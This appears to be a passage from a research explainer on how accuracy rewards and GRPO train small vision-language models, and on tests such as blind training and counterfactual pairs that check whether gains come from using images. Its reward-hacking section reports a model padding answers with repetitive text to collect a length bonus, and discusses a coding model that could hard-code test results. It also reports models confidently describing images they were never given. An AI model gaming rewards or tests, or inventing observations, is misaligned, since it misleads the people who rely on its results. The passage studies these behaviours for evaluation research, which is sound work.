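# Accuracy rewards and shortcut learning in small vision-language models

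## What is an accuracy reward, and what can it not see?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve such a model after its initial training. The model answers questions with known correct answers, a program scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest score is an accuracy reward, which depends only on whether the final answer extracted from the response matches the reference answer. Many recipes add a format reward, a bonus for putting the reasoning or the answer inside prescribed tags, regardless of what the tags contain.

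The method needs no human or second model to grade answers, and scores on visual benchmarks usually rise with it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers interpret these gains as improvements in perception as well as reasoning. That interpretation assumes that a model has to use the image to answer correctly. The assumption is easiest to examine in small models, which have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). It starts to look doubtful when we work through the arithmetic of a single training step.

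### The parts of a small vision-language model

Most models in this range have an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, which much of the research studies, is typical. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The projector (called the "merger" in the report) joins every block of four neighbouring vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network. The output vector, called an image token, has the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model (2,048 numbers in the 3B model and 3,584 in the 7B). Each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 448 pixels square becomes 256 tokens.

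The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the question in one sequence. The image tokens sit in its context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The model then writes its response one token at a time. It can use both the image and the text at every step, but nothing in the design requires it to use the image. If the wording of a question makes one answer likely, the model can give that answer without using the image.

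The encoder has the same depth and width in the 3B and 7B versions, so nearly all of the size difference is in the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family with the same three modules, plus direct connections that carry features from inside the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. The family's dense models have 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the two smallest use a lighter encoder of 300 million parameters.

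Pretraining adjusts all of these parts. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all the parts together on roughly two trillion. Reinforcement learning often adjusts fewer of them. Ye and colleagues froze the encoder and projector in all their runs except two long ones, and *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) describes a recipe for the 7B model that also freezes the encoder. The training software that Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *VLM-R1* lets users train everything, freeze the encoder, or train only a small set of added weights to save memory.

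If the encoder and projector are frozen, a given picture yields the same image tokens before and after training, so any change in visual skill must come from how the language model uses them. Some evidence suggests that most of the change happens in the language model anyway. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, the accuracy of probes stayed about level in the encoder and rose in the middle and final layers of the language model. Probes are small classifiers used to read information from a model's internal activity. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) likewise traces the consistent changes to middle and late layers, and finds no uniform improvement in perception.

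*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) provides contrary evidence. After 1,500 training steps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder from the reinforcement-trained model was 1.93 percentage points more accurate at classifying ordinary photographs than the encoder from a model trained to imitate reference answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). This result compares two kinds of training, so it does not by itself show how much the encoder changed from its starting point.

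### One step of training

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics in text. For each prompt, here an image with a question, the current model writes a group of different responses. Ye and colleagues sampled five per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A program extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the reference, checks the format, and assigns a reward r. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages:

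Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over the group, so a response counts as good or bad only relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Unlike proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, GRPO does not train a second network to estimate the expected reward.

Every token of a response carries the response's advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update makes all of those tokens more likely in their contexts; if negative, less likely. For each token the algorithm maximizes

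min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the model now being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing ρ beyond a small margin ε. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the price of drifting. Since the whole response shares one advantage, the sentence that reads a crucial number off a diagram gets the same push as the filler around it.

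In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the accuracy reward for vision-language models as R(o, a), where o is the model's response to an image I and a question q, and a is the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to a, and 0 otherwise. It is computed without the image or the reasoning that precedes the final answer, so it cannot check the answer against either.

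Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with two angles marked 65° and 55°, and the question asks only for the third angle, x. The right answer is 60°. The model writes five responses, all in the required format. The reward gives half a point for a correct answer and half a point for following the format, as in Ye and colleagues' main experiments.

| Response | Route to the answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
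|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads 65° and 55°, subtracts both from 180° | 60° | 1 | +1.22 |
| B | Ignores the diagram, supposes an equilateral triangle | 60° | 1 | +1.22 |
| C | Reads both angles correctly, slips in the subtraction | 50° | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| D | Misreads 65° as 85° | 40° | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| E | Ignores the diagram, supposes a right angle | 90° | 0.5 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.245, which gives 0.3/0.245 = +1.22 for the correct responses and −0.2/0.245 = −0.82 for the others. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it means. The version that divides by n − 1 gives +1.10 and −0.73, and the pattern is the same.)

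Accuracy alone would have produced the same advantages. The rewards would be 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.49, so each correct answer's advantage would again be 0.6/0.49, or 1.22. Subtracting the mean removes the half point for format, which every answer receives, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving of the accuracy term. Other weightings give the same result. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) describes a setup in which a wrong but well-formatted answer earns 0.1; if correct answers earn 1, the five advantages are unchanged.

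Format affects the update only when responses in the same group differ in it. If all five answers were wrong and one also lacked its tags, the four tagged answers would each get a reward of 0.5 and the untagged one would get 0. The update would then favour the tagged answers, at +0.5 each against −2 for the untagged one. Such groups are common at the very start of training. In the first step of three runs with real images, Ye and colleagues found both right and wrong answers in 58 to 67% of the groups for their main type of question, while 80 to 84% of the groups contained some difference in reward. Over the first five steps, the gap between the two figures averaged about six percentage points.

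When all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the accuracy reward provides no training signal. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of five responses contains both correct and incorrect answers with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This probability is 15/16 when p = 1/2 and under 1/4 when p = 1/20.

Response A used the diagram, while response B would have been the same with a blank page instead of the diagram. Both earn +1.22, so the update reinforces B's guess as much as A's reading of the diagram. Response C read the diagram correctly and made one arithmetic slip, but the update pushes it down along with the wild guess E. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of the objective averages over the tokens within each response. This gives A and B equal total weight, but if B is a tenth as long as A, each of its tokens counts ten times as much.

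Lucky guesses get the largest advantages on hard questions. When a fraction p of the group is correct and the format is constant, a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This is 1.22 when two of five responses are correct and 2 when only one is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. When reading the image mostly fails, a lone correct guess therefore has the largest advantage in its group.

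Over a training run of thousands of prompts, an accuracy reward favors reading the diagram over guessing only if reading is right more often. A single step shows little about this, since a guess that earns the reward once will fail on other prompts. If responses that read the diagram are right 70% of the time and guesses 30%, reading collects more positive advantages over the run and should become more common. But a small model that perceives images poorly may read diagrams correctly only 40% of the time, and guesses may do equally well if the question set has predictable answers. The reward then favors neither strategy. Ye and colleagues give a similar account, in which optimization can strengthen strategies that don't use the image when those strategies are enough to earn the reward.

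The effect of training also depends on what the model could already do, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model writes. *DeepSeekMath* found that after training, a majority vote over several samples from its 7B text model was right more often, but the samples were no more likely to include at least one right answer. The paper concludes that training mainly promoted correct responses the model could already produce. Training could equally reinforce guessing from the question's wording if the model can already do that.

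### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A shortcut is a way to reach rewarded answers without using the skill the designers meant the task to teach. In visual tasks that skill is usually grounding, which means basing the answer on what the image shows. Ye and colleagues built a shortcut on purpose. They drew labelled points on a coordinate grid and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In their tests of named points, grounding has the narrower sense of locating the point and reading its value. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 prompts, some asking for a coordinate and some for a point's label. A second version of each prompt added a caption of the image, written by a larger model that did not know the question. The captions alone were enough to answer 58% of the coordinate questions on scenes with eight points and 44.5% on scenes with twelve.

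Both versions brought the accuracy part of the reward to 0.97 or higher within 30 steps. On new scenes with twenty points, with only the image to go on, the untrained model scored 42.5%. Training without captions added 32 percentage points, and training with captions added 12. Supplying captions during the test as well did not close the gap. The two models had earned nearly the same reward with different skills, and the answers the scoring program rewarded were correct.

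Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make their model reason at greater length by adding 0.001 to the reward for every extra token. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the trained model wrote that the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person, and so on, repeating itself until it hit the length limit. Responses grew much longer during training, but accuracy barely changed.

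Under a broad reading of "purpose", response B in the triangle example is also reward hacking, because the model was supposed to look at the image. It is still useful to distinguish reward hacking from shortcut learning by asking whether a flawless check of the final answer would fix the problem. In the giraffe example it would, because rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to ramble. It would change nothing for the captions, because those answers already pass. Fixing that problem requires different questions or a reward that assesses more than the final answer. Faulty scoring rules also occur outside such experiments, for instance in the object-detection rewards of Shen and colleagues.

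A model can take a shortcut or hack its reward without thinking about the reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from "reward-seeking", where a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect points, and never finishes the race, hacks its reward with no concept of what a reward is. A coding model may notice that it could hard-code the test results, but write the program properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the hack. It is then seeking reward while behaving as intended. Meinke considers reward-seeking common in current models. Training can promote response B without any reward-seeking, because the update raises the response's probability regardless of the model's reasoning.

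### How the recipe reached small vision-language models

Researchers suspected that models were answering visual questions without using the image before this kind of training existed. A model trained on many questions about bananas can answer "yellow" without using the picture, and researchers call reliance on such regularities a reliance on language priors. Ye and colleagues trace the early countermeasures. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues balanced a standard question-answering dataset with complementary images, so that the wording alone would reveal less about the answer. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues made the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, and the accuracy of existing models fell sharply. By 2020 Geirhos and colleagues were treating shortcut learning as a general problem of deep neural networks.

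The current recipe comes from work on text models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a large language model that learned to reason from equally weighted accuracy and format rewards. During training, its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it wrote longer responses in which it began to check and reconsider its work. DeepSeek left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it believed human patterns might limit what the model could discover. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training. An answer-only reward is therefore a deliberate trade-off, since it leaves the reasoning unchecked but makes it hard for a model to earn reward for a wrong answer.

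Within weeks, several groups applied the recipe to images. In March 2025 Zhou and colleagues presented VisualThinker-R1-Zero, which they describe as the first successful replication of R1's longer responses and spontaneous second thoughts in a multimodal model of 2 billion parameters. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B without any supervised fine-tuning and trained it for 1,500 steps on synthetic questions about spatial relations, depth and counting. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format. Accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial perception with 2,638 questions, rose from 31.38% to 59.47%. During training, the model also began to write remarks such as "But wait! I can think of something else."

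Part of the 28-point gain must come from learning to give a usable answer at all. The untrained model scored 0.16% on the benchmark's depth questions, far below what picking one of two objects at random would give, and it reportedly tended to write HTML code. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 57.84%, less than two points below reinforcement learning.

Another result in the same paper bears more directly on what the reward misses. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same training to the instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy rose by eight to ten points, but the written reasoning became short and trivial. Asked whether a box or a desk was nearer to the camera, the model wrote, "I will measure the distance from the camera to each object", and then answered that it was the box, without writing down any measurements. Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing the encoder in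 one run and the language model in another. Both runs did better than the one that trained everything, but their responses were still short and trivial. The model may still have used the picture, since the language model can use image tokens without describing them. But the results show that accuracy can rise while the written reasoning carries no information, and that the written reasoning is a poor guide to whether the model used the picture.

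### Why researchers use small models

The main reason is limited computing resources. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on four data-centre graphics processors. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits GRPO with cutting memory needs by roughly half, because it doesn't train a second network, and calls this a critical advantage on limited hardware. Sampling a group of responses for every prompt uses up some of the saved memory, and larger models need more memory for this step.

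Controlled experiments require many training runs. To find out what caused a model to learn something, a researcher has to retrain it with one thing changed, such as the images blanked out (blind training), and then repeat both runs with different random seeds. Ye and colleagues needed more than thirty GRPO runs for one paper. An academic group can afford that with models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. The weights of these models are also public, so others can freeze parts of a model or probe its layers.

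This convenience has narrowed the evidence, because nearly all of the work above trains Qwen models and much of it uses the same small dataset, Geometry3K, which has 2,101 training problems and 601 test problems about diagrams. Results from one model family on school geometry may not carry over to photographs, medical scans or much larger models. The underlying difficulty persists in larger models, though. Wang and colleagues had annotators sort wrong answers from a model with 397 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward, and perception errors were the largest group. They also judge that most existing training data does not require visual evidence throughout a chain of reasoning.

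## How can one test whether a higher score comes from looking at the image?

A lucky guess raises a benchmark score as much as a careful reading of the image does, and the same is true of an accuracy reward. The model's written reasoning does not prove that it looked at the image either, even when the reasoning describes the image in detail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models about images without attaching any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones the models write about real images.

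Researchers change one thing and measure how accuracy changes. They can remove the image during testing or training, alter a single fact in the image, vary the hints in the question, or move information from the text into the image. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first takes one extra evaluation run, and the last needed ten annotators and a thousand physics problems, each in four versions.

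### Removing the image at test

A researcher can ask every question twice, with and without its image. If accuracy barely falls without the image, the model can get most of its correct answers from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) traces such answers to two sources: wording or answer options that leave only one plausible choice, and general knowledge already in the language model.

The simplest summary is accuracy without the image ("blind" accuracy) divided by accuracy with it, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage-score. This ratio gives credit for guessing. A model that scores 50% on four-option questions with the image and 25% without it has kept nothing but lucky guesses, yet its ratio is 0.5. Ye and colleagues correct for this with chance-corrected blind retention:

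blind retention = (blind accuracy − c) / (image accuracy − c)

Here c is the accuracy that guessing would give. For multiple-choice questions it is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options, and for free-form answers it is zero. The model in the example has a retention of 0.

The correction matters for two benchmarks used to test the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. BLINK consists of perception tasks, and MathVerse consists of mathematics problems with diagrams.

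| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

On BLINK, the model beats guessing by 11.6 points with the image and 3.2 points without it, so it keeps about a quarter of its advantage over guessing when the image is removed. On MathVerse, the margins are 20.5 and 13.4 points, so it keeps about two thirds. The 95% intervals for these fractions, 0.09 to 0.45 and 0.57 to 0.74, do not overlap. Judging by the raw ratios, which do not account for guessing, the image would seem to matter equally little on both benchmarks.

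Subtracting one accuracy from the other would also have hidden the contrast, since the drops are similar, at 8.4 and 7.1 points. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports plain differences, which work well enough there because removing the image lowers accuracy by 34 to 61 points even on its easiest questions.

If a model keeps most of its score without the image, that does not prove it is taking a shortcut, because the text may legitimately contain what the model needs. MathVerse sorts its questions by how much information the text carries, so the effect of removing the image can be measured for each type of question instead of being averaged over the whole benchmark. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, replaced the test images with blank ones and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B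 lost 4.3 points on the "text dominant" questions and 25.9 on the "vision intensive" ones.

If blanking the images does not lower the score, the result is ambiguous for another reason. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, the untrained 3B model scored 18.9% with blank images and 18.2% with the real ones. Either the problems do not need their pictures or the model cannot use them. The 7B model scored 5.3 points lower with blank images, so the pictures do contain useful information, and the 3B model's failure to use it is probably part of the explanation.

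Retention also becomes unreliable when a model's score with images is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Ye and colleagues tested InternVL3-9B on the multiple-choice part of the ViRL39K training set. It scored 0.294 with images and 0.205 without, against a chance level of 0.268, which gives a retention of −2.4 with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance even with images, so its retention is undefined. The choice of c can matter just as much. On the yes/no questions of HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a retention of 0.79 if c is 0 and −0.26 if c is 0.5.

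Models also differ in how they respond to a missing image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. The share of responses without a readable answer rose from 0 to 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and from 10.3% to 67.5% for gpt-5-nano, but only from 0 to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. If refusals count as errors, a model that refuses to answer without the image will seem to depend on it more than one that guesses.

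Substituting a gray canvas can prevent refusals, but a model may then give the same default answer to every question, so its blind accuracy depends on how often that answer is right. In the coordinate tests of Ye and colleagues, the untrained 7B model answered every question about a gray canvas with 0, which was never a correct coordinate. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that, with no image at all, several models answered "no" to all 300 questions in a yes/no test and so scored exactly 50%. Blacking out part of the image had a much smaller effect, lowering the accuracy of one model, LLaVA, from 94% to 88% or 78%, depending on how much was covered.

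Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on three benchmarks than when they sent the question without mentioning the missing image. They suggest that a model acting as if it had an image uses hidden regularities in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. Blind accuracy under a single prompt is therefore at best a lower bound on the accuracy a model can reach from the text alone.

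When a few models each answer once with the image and once without it, the comparison is much more informative about a benchmark as a whole than about any one question. Degtiarev and colleagues show why it is risky to use this test to pick out individual questions that do not need their image. On 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, or 20.2%, their three models were on average exactly as accurate without the image as with it. But on 164 of those questions every model was wrong both times, and all three models were right without the image on only 26. To estimate how many ties would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the no-image results across questions 999 times, and ties averaged 17.0%. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points are evidence about the questions.

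### Training a blind control

Removing the test image describes a finished model. To find out whether training images produced a gain, researchers need a blind-trained model for comparison, with the same starting point, questions, reward and number of steps. They then test both models with real images. The two gains over the untrained model give two measures:

blind share = gain from blind training / gain from training with real images

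visually attributable gain = gain from training with real images − gain from blind training

Suppose a model scores 40% before training, 60% after training with real images, and 52% after blind training. Blind training gains 12 points and training with real images gains 20, so the blind share is 12/20, or 0.6. Because both gains start from the same score, the visually attributable gain is the difference between the two trained models' scores, or 8 points.

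Papers use different names for these measures. Ye and colleagues call the blind share a recovery share. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, call it the blind-gain ratio and call the visually attributable gain the grounded residual. They write the blind-gain ratio as ρ with the subscript "blind", the same symbol that Ye and colleagues use for blind retention. Retention compares two tests of one model, whereas the blind share compares two training runs. The blind share can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and published values range from about 0 to more than 1.

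A test can withhold the image in several ways. A uniform canvas or an empty image slot removes the visual evidence. A random picture from elsewhere in the dataset, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, replaces it with misleading evidence. A caption keeps some of the visual information but delivers it as text. Zhang and colleagues also ran the opposite control, keeping the pictures but deleting the question and its conditions from the text. This did not remove all of that information, because geometry diagrams often show the given values and mark the unknown angle or side with a question mark.

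A blind share of 0.6 means that training without images can produce 60% of the gain, but the model trained with images may not have made 60% of its own gain in the same way. It may have become better at reading angles while the model trained without images became better at algebra, and both could then score higher on the same problems. Comparing which questions each model newly solves helps, but it cannot fully separate these two sources of improvement.

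The two runs also differ in how much useful feedback they get. In one of Ye and colleagues' coordinate experiments, the blind run's average accuracy reward was 0.0008 at the first step and only 0.031 at the thirtieth, by which time the real-image runs were close to the maximum of 1. In most groups every response was wrong, so the accuracy reward gave no signal. This is expected when a task needs the image, but it also means that the blind control had much less successful practice in every respect.

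The blind share divides one noisy gain by another, so it depends on how the runs are compared. Ye and colleagues compare their runs at the same training step, and when they have several random seeds, they average the gains before dividing. For their outside benchmarks, Xiang and colleagues compare the highest gain each run reached at any point, which favours the run whose scores fluctuate more. With either method, part of both gains may come from tidier answer formatting, which requires separate controls.

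### Needing the image and learning from images

A model can need the image at test time even if it learned nothing from images during training. Suppose a geometry problem takes two steps, reading the numbers off the diagram and calculating with them. Before training, a model reads the numbers correctly 60% of the time and then calculates correctly half the time, so it solves 30% of the problems. Training without images raises its calculation accuracy to 80% but doesn't change its reading accuracy. It now solves 48% of the problems with real images and almost none without them.

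Removing the image at test would show that the whole 18-point gain depends on it. A blind control, meaning a model trained without pictures, would show that the gain did not come from training on pictures. Both findings are true because better calculation helps only when the model has numbers to calculate with.

Real models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues use both normal and altered images in training and in testing, which separates the effect of images during training from their effect at test. Blank test images lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks by 15.9 points. The drop was 18.6 points after ordinary training on geometry problems and 16.8 points after training on the same problems with blank images. The model trained on blank images therefore still depended on images at test, slightly more than the untrained model did.

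In principle, training images could also teach a model that a certain kind of diagram usually contains a right angle, and the model could later answer "90°" without using the image in the question. A small drop in score after removing the image therefore doesn't rule out that training images had an effect. A large drop isn't evidence that training improved perception either.

### Counterfactual pairs

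Both tests so far remove the whole image, so they tell us little about which part of it a model uses. Counterfactual pairs change only one fact in the image. In one pair of coordinate plots from Ye and colleagues, the model has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest of eight points. That point, K8, lies at (−1, −1) in the first image and at (6, −1) in the second. The question and the rest of the image stay the same, but the correct answer changes from −1 to 6.

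A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. With N pairs,

pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σ CₐC_b

where Cₐ is 1 if the answer to the first image of a pair is correct and 0 otherwise, and C_b is the same for the second image. Ye and colleagues take this scoring rule from two benchmarks of 2024, MMVP and NaturalBench.

A model that ignores the image scores zero on this measure, provided that it always picks its most likely answer. It receives the same text for both images, so it gives the same answer. No answer is correct for both, so at least one of Cₐ and C_b is 0, which makes their product 0. On ordinary accuracy, this model would score 50% on the K8 pair if it always answered −1.

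The guarantee fails if the model samples its answers at random. If it ignores the image and gives the first correct answer with probability p and the second with probability q, it gets both questions in the pair right with probability pq, which can be as high as 1/4 when it gives each answer half the time. The guarantee also does not cover questions scored one at a time. Ye and colleagues score some of their coordinate tasks that way, so they measure accuracy without the image directly on those tasks. On one such set, every model, trained or not, got 7 to 8% right without the image.

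On the 600 pairs that ask about a named point, the results match the theory. Every model tested scored exactly zero without the images. With the images, the untrained 3B model solved 45.5% of the pairs and the 7B model 76.8%.

Paired scoring can reveal a failure that ordinary accuracy understates. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a test in which the model sees two images and chooses the one that matches a caption. Each group uses the same two images with two captions, and the correct choice is different for each caption. Before a round of training on its own failures, the model described both images at some length and got both captions right in 74.3% of groups. Afterwards it answered with just "First" or "Second", chose the same image for both captions in about half the groups, and got both right in 49.6%.

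When the model chose different images for the two captions, it was right 96 to 97% of the time both before and after training. Calculated from these figures, its accuracy on single captions would have fallen from about 86% to 74%, roughly half the drop in its paired score. Asking the trained model to describe the images first recovered 10.7 points on average, so it had not simply lost the ability to tell the images apart.

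A model could also pass by changing its answer whenever anything in the picture changes. To catch this, Ye and colleagues include pairs in which the image changes but the correct answer does not. A simpler test swaps images between questions and counts how often the response changes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) warns that comparing whole responses makes models that write long explanations look extremely sensitive to the image, because their wording varies even when their answer stays the same. The test therefore has to compare only the extracted answers. When only answers were compared, the paper's own model, CORAL, chose the same option after 70% of swaps.

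A model can fail a pair because it ignored the image or because it misread it. Good pairs are also difficult to build, because the edit may leave a trace that distinguishes the two images. To check for such traces in their test of finding the lowest or highest point, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish the paired images using file properties, image statistics and features from another vision model. Two of their three development sets narrowly failed this check in one of three repetitions. Researchers can redraw computer-generated plots until they pass, but they have much less control over photographs.

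### Varying how much the question gives away

Pair accuracy can show that an answer depends on a particular fact in the image, but getting to that fact may take several steps. On a crowded plot, a model has to work out which point the question means, find it and read its coordinate. Ye and colleagues separate these steps by asking for the same coordinate with three amounts of help:

| Level | Question about the K8 scene | What the model still has to do |
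|---|---|---|
| Marked location | Names K8, and an arrow in the plot points to it | Read the value |
| Named target | Names K8, without an arrow | Find K8 and read the value |
| Relation only | Asks about "the point with the smallest y-coordinate" | Work out which point is meant, find it and read the value |

The easier versions also mention that K8 has the smallest y-coordinate, so the wording stays similar. A separate question asks only for the label of the lowest point.

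The differences between levels show where a model has trouble. On new plots with twenty points, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 61% of the time with the arrow and 62% with only the name, so the arrow gave no measurable help. With only the relation, it was right 42.5% of the time, as already mentioned, though it could name the correct point in 82.5% of cases. If naming the point and reading its value were independent steps, its accuracy would have been 0.825 × 0.62, or about 51%. The shortfall suggests that combining the steps is itself difficult, or that the points the model has trouble identifying are also harder to read.

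Testing a model at each level before and after training shows which operation improved. After Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on geometry problems with real images, its pair accuracy rose by 14.3 points on plots with a marked point, but by 1.8 points when the question only named the point. The second change was statistically equivalent to zero within a five-point margin they had set in advance. A single visual score would have combined the two results into a moderate improvement in "perception".

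A gain on marked points still does not show that training images taught the model to read values. Blind training might improve the same operation, for instance by making the model answer more carefully, so the levels need a blind control. The levels are also harder to define for some tasks. The steps are easy to separate on a coordinate grid, where every point has a label and an exact position, but it is much less clear what would correspond to an arrow or a name when the question is whether a chest X-ray looks normal.

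### Moving a problem from text into the image

The SeePhys Pro benchmark of Xiang and colleagues applies a similar idea to full physics problems. Instead of varying the hints, it keeps the problem the same and moves its information step by step from the text into the image. Annotators prepared four versions of each of 1,000 problems, with the same physics, solution and answer:

- Level 1 states everything in text.
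- Level 2 puts the structure in a diagram, for example how a circuit is connected, and leaves the quantities in the text.
- Level 3 also moves the quantities and labels into the diagram.
- Level 4 adds the problem statement in handwriting, so that the whole problem is a single image.

If Aₙ is a model's accuracy at level n, the total drop A₁ − A₄ is the sum of three smaller drops. A₁ − A₂ is the drop from having to see the structure, A₂ − A₃ is the drop from having to read quantities and attach them to the right objects, and A₃ − A₄ is the drop from having to read the rendered page. Across fifteen models, most of them much larger than 8 billion parameters, these drops averaged 3.0, 7.4 and 2.9 points, so reading and attaching quantities was the hardest step. A group of 100 high-school students showed no such decline on a subset of the problems, scoring 54% at Level 1 and 56% at Level 4.

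Average accuracy can hide a lot of inconsistency, so Xiang and colleagues also count how many problems a model solves at all four levels. GPT-5.4 solved 67.4% of problems at Level 1, but only 32.6% of all problems at all four levels. They also check how many of the problems a model solved at Level 1 it also solved at Level 4, which was 64.8% for GPT-5.4. The 35.2% it missed somewhat overstates the effect of the image, because a model whose answers vary from run to run would miss some of those problems even if it saw the text version again.

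To test training, Xiang and colleagues measure how much of a gap disappears:

gap closure = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

A closure of 1 means that the gap has vanished, 0 that it is unchanged, and a negative value that it has grown. The reasoning behind the measure is that better physics should help at every level, whereas better use of the image should help most where the image carries the most information. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on physics problems that need their images, once normally and once with every image black:

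| Qwen3-VL-4B | Level 1 | Level 4 | Total gap | Gap closure | Level 4 ÷ Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 | – | 0.65 |
| Normal training | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 | −1.14 | 0.59 |
| Blind training | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 | −1.26 | 0.62 |

Accuracy rose at both levels, but the gap more than doubled. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mostly from general problem solving, such as choosing the right law and handling equations.

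The negative closures are less serious than they look, however, because a gap in percentage points can grow simply because a model solves more problems. The untrained model solved only 9.9% at Level 1, so its gap could not have been larger than 9.9 points. If normal training had left the ratio between the levels at 0.65, the gap would still have widened to about 6.5 points, which accounts for three of the four points of increase. The ratio fell only slightly. The results therefore provide no evidence that training on real images improved the visual steps, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

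This test also takes the most work of the tests, because someone has to redraw the problems by hand. The levels differ in other ways besides where the information appears. Level 4 requires reading handwriting, and Qwen-3.5-9B scored 17.5 points higher with a diagram than with text alone, which is hard to explain as a penalty for using images.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on the claim. Removing the image or using counterfactual pairs is enough to show that a model uses the image. Showing that training on images taught the model to use them better also requires a blind control, which is a model trained the same way but without the images. Ideally, the comparison uses questions that isolate the skill being studied.

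| Test | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image at test | The model needs the image to answer these questions | Leaves open what training taught; refusals, default answers and prompt wording affect the result |
| Train a blind control | Training images contributed to the gain | Requires a second training run; cannot show how the real-image model made its own gain |
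| Counterfactual pairs | The answer follows a particular fact in the image | Clean pairs are hard to make outside synthetic images; a failure may be misreading |
| Vary the hints in the question | A particular step, such as finding or reading a point, is weak or has improved | Evidence comes from coordinate plots; gains still need a blind control |
| Move the problem from text into the image | The model can still solve a problem when the image carries the information | Costly to build; gaps in points tend to grow with overall accuracy |

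## What does a model learn when its training images are blanked out?

Three research groups have trained models of 3 or 4 billion parameters on visual questions with the images removed or blanked, then tested them with the images restored. The models improved every time. Blind training produced about half the gain of training with real images on geometry problems, and a larger gain than real images on physics problems. The groups explain these results differently. The models may have learned textual shortcuts, or they may have become better at solving problems in general, which also helps when an image is present.

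### The size of the gains

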